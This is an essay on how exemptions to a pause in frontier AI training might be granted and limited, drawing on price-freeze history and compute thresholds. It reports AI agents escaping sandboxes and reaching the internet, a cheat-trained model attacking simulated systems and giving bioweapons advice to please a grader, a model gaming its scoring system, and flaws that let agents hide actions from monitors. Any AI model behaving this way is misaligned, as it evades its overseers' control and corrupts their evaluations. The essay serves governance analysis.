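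In September OpenAI tested its defenses by having AI agents try to break out of their *sandboxes*, the isolated systems that contain them. The agents found flaws that let them, in OpenAI's words, "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". If the agents ran on OpenAI's most capable models, the company had exempted the test from its own pause on tool use, and the test then reproduced the problem that had caused the pause.

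The tests were probably still worth doing. OpenAI reports that it fixed the flaws before restarting training, and that it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It also planned to restart as soon as it could, so any flaw it missed would have mattered within days. Such tests would be harder to justify during a pause meant to last for years.

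Anthropic ran a safety experiment that would be easier to exempt. It trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, to see what would happen without the company's quality controls. In later tests, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other organizations' systems, and it was willing to give advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. But the sandbox and the systems were simulated by another AI model, which made up the result of every action. None of the publicly available models Anthropic put through the same cybersecurity tests behaved as badly.

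The trained model was also of a class that Anthropic already had, so the experiment didn't require a more capable one. A pause could limit its exemption for safety research to models that are no more capable than existing ones and have no connection to real systems. Somebody would still have to guard the trained model, since a thief could connect it to real tools.

The researchers' purpose is, by itself, a poor test of whether training should be exempt from a pause. OpenAI now applies its alignment techniques across more stages of RL training, so the same run can make a model both safer and better at its tasks. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, does both. A company that wanted to continue an ordinary run during a pause could therefore truthfully describe part of it as alignment work, which is an example of category drift.

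### Proposals for a wider pause

A company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals. Anthropic's August post therefore separates pacing within a company, where managers choose safety over speed, from pacing across the field, which requires companies and governments to coordinate. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees had recently signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter calling for more coordination across the field. The letter did not set rules, so it left the question of exceptions to whoever would write the rules.

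Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would make the same commitment. None of these steps determines who would be excused from a slower pace. But evaluators inside a company could check whether a "safety" run was what the company claimed, which a government office reading an application could not easily do.

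OpenAI has more recently proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. The proposal leaves open where the first threshold should be and how a developer would pass the check. Those details will determine how much developers need exceptions, because nobody will need one if the check is easy, while every developer that reaches the threshold will ask for one if the check is nearly impossible to pass.

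The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligent AI, has drafted an international agreement to limit AI training. The November 2025 version would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those that use more than 10^22. Smaller runs would be exempt from both restrictions, and people could keep using existing AI applications. The draft also allows for exemptions in fields such as safety evaluation, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, subject to oversight.

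The lower threshold is an exclusion, while a carve-out for medical technology is more like an exemption. The carve-out's effect depends on what counts as medical. A narrow model that reads X-rays clearly qualifies. A general model that can design drugs, write software and plan a business would also be useful in medicine, but exempting it would defeat the agreement's purpose.

A compute threshold also needs a rule against splitting training into smaller runs. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^23 operations, a tenth of the limit, then continues training it in 19 more runs of that size. Each run is legal, but together they use twice the limit. Officials can prevent this by applying the limit to the total compute used to train a model.

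### Holding down a total and holding down a maximum

Governments used the price freezes to hold down average prices. If a government exempts a tenth of the economy and prices there rise by 5 percent, the overall index rises by 0.5 percent. The other nine-tenths are still frozen, so the freeze keeps most of its effect.

A pause meant to keep the most capable AI model from improving aims to limit the maximum capability across developers rather than the average. Suppose ten developers stop training when the leader's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and the other nine developers' best models each score 90. If an official exempts the leader and its next model is 5 percent better, the average score rises only from 91 to 91.5, but the highest score rises from 100 to 105. Keeping the other nine developers paused does not offset that increase.

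Which developer gets the exception matters a great deal. If one of the nine developers at 90 improves by 5 percent, it reaches 94.5 and the maximum stays at 100. It would have to improve by more than 11 percent to move the frontier. Officials can therefore be fairly generous to developers who are far behind, as long as they can measure the gap.

Exempting the leading AI developer from a pause also weakens the case for refusing exemptions to others. Under a price freeze, officials who have exempted one industry still gain a lot by refusing the next. But once the leading AI developer has moved ahead, refusing a rival no longer holds the frontier in place and mainly increases the leader's advantage. The rival will point this out, and so may a government that doesn't want one company far ahead of the rest.

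If progress is uncertain, exceptions after the first can add to the risk. Suppose each of ten developers, if exempted, has an independent 10 percent chance of a dangerous breakthrough during the pause. One exception creates a 10 percent risk, three create about 27 percent, and exempting all ten creates about 65 percent. On these assumptions, a pause with one exception is much better than no pause.

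OpenAI and Anthropic paused for a somewhat different reason, mainly to keep their agents from acting outside their limits. That risk grows with the number of runs. Exempting a tenth of runs would leave about a tenth of the risk if all runs were equally dangerous, but Anthropic notes that cyber evaluations are unusually likely to lead agents outside their limits, because they reward persistence in getting around obstacles and evaluators run them many thousands of times. If those evaluations are the exempted tenth, they could easily account for most of the risk.

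An AI capability developed under an exception is also harder to reverse than a price increase. If an official revokes a shop's exception to a price freeze, the shop can lower its prices the next day. An AI developer can delete a model, but its researchers will remember how they made it, and deleting it achieves little if others have copied it.

Training is easier to reverse if the developer acts early. In February, Anthropic saw that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to trick its scoring system, so the company threw away three days of training and resumed from a copy saved before the problem began. An exception that requires saved copies and frequent tests would keep such reversals possible, but only until somebody releases or steals the model.

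### Hardship, inequity and essential need

A training pause can cause real hardship. Suppose a small developer rents computers for $5 million a month under a contract it can't cancel, and has $20 million in the bank. A six-month pause would ruin it within four months unless it could earn money some other way. A large developer has a weaker claim. Liu reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but it had already lost $9.3 billion in the first quarter, before its pauses. An official assessing the harm caused by the pauses would have to exclude most of those losses.

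Officials can also help the small developer without letting it train a new model. They could pay part of its rent, or let it use the computers to run existing models for customers. When the Cost of Living Council refused a higher price, it usually had nothing else to offer, because the price was the problem. The AI developer's problem is money, which it can get in other ways. If a pause is meant to hold down a maximum, a government should nearly always relieve hardship this way.

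Claims of inequity will be harder to refuse. Suppose two developers are training similar models, and one finishes the day before a pause begins while the other needs another week. The second developer is like the laundry with the late price review, because it fell behind only due to the date. An official could let it train just until its model matched its competitor's. This would not raise the maximum capability, just as the Little Steel formula let workers with lagging wages catch up without giving the leaders a new claim to a raise.

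An exception that lets one developer catch up with another requires a measure of capability that both accept, but models differ in what they do well. One model might match its competitor at writing software but be much better at finding security flaws. The exception would also leave two companies with a frontier model instead of one, creating more opportunities for theft or careless mistakes by employees. I expect catch-up exceptions to be tolerable in a short pause if officials test the models as they advance, but much less so if the existing frontier model is already dangerous.

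Developers can also claim inequity when a rival gets an exception for some other reason. If one developer is allowed to train a larger model for medical research, its nine competitors will say that the model will also help it in every other market, and they may well be right. One exception could therefore lead to several more claims, far more than the pay council of 1978–80 seems to have faced. Officials could limit this by requiring the exempted developer to use the model only for the approved medical work until the pause ends, so that its rivals would fall behind only in medicine.

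A rival may not need a formal exception, because the pause may not cover it in the first place. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it revised that policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company thus wrote itself an exception for inequity. The reasoning is understandable, since a careful developer that stops alone may leave the frontier to careless ones. But if every developer adopts the same policy and none has a significant lead, none will pause, even if they would all prefer that everyone did.

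President Trump made a national version of this argument in September. He said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. He treated a lead as a reason to keep going, whereas under Anthropic's revised policy a lead makes a pause possible. A government that won't pause when it is ahead, and would feel even less able to when it is behind, would never pause.

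The case for an essential-need exemption is strongest in cybersecurity. While testing its defenses in September, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February without knowing it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version until OpenAI told them about the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected systems, so it would not have been sensible to delay the repair until the end of a long pause.

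But this is an argument for letting defenders use the models that already exist. To justify training a more capable model, an applicant should have to show that existing models can't do the job and that the public can't wait. In medicine, likewise, a hospital that already uses an AI system to read scans should be able to keep using it, and a small specialized replacement would not advance the most capable AI. A developer who wants to train the world's most capable general model because it might cure a disease has a weaker claim, however important the disease, unless the delay would cost lives that no other use of the money and computers could save. This condition is hard to judge, and people with a sick relative will reasonably want officials to judge it generously.

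Defense exemptions are harder still, because a military may have an urgent need but will want to keep the evidence secret, so other countries can't check whether the need is real. If each government can approve its own military training runs, the pause has the same weakness as the whaling permits, and one country's runs give others a reason to start their own. A shared inspection body could check how much compute a run used without seeing what the model was for, which would let it enforce a limit on the size of runs but not on their purpose.

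### How small an exception can be

Officials running an AI pause could probably manage exceptions better than the price controllers did, because few companies can train a model at the frontier, while the 1971 freeze applied to millions of businesses. An office with ten possible applicants could spend weeks on each request, consult its own experts and hear every competitor's objections, so it would never have to approve a backlog unread. But each applicant would be rich, well informed and important enough to appeal directly to a president.

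Frontier training also requires large facilities that use hundreds of megawatts and are hard to hide. But a data center that serves customers looks much the same from outside as one that trains a model, so inspectors would need to know what the computers were doing. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. An outside inspector who depends on a company's records could miss the same actions that the company's own monitors miss.

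Monitoring also takes compute. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it monitors, meaning the compute used to run a model rather than train it. That is a large expense for a whole company but a modest one for a few exempted projects, and a government could reasonably make the applicant pay it.

Officials can also limit both the compute and the purpose of an exception. A safety team might get 1 percent of the compute of a frontier run for 60 days, with no internet access and no right to use the result in a product. A purpose limit alone would depend on the team's honesty, but with so little compute, even a team that misused the exception completely probably couldn't train a new frontier model. Without the purpose limit, the team could spend its whole allowance on ordinary product research.

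The limit on compute will weaken if the pause lasts. Suppose better training methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a developer at the limit could build a model that would originally have taken eight times that much compute. Those better methods may come from small exempted experiments, so a team can help advance future capabilities without training a large model itself. Officials would then have to lower the limit from time to time, and each reduction would mean that some previously unrestricted work needs an exception.
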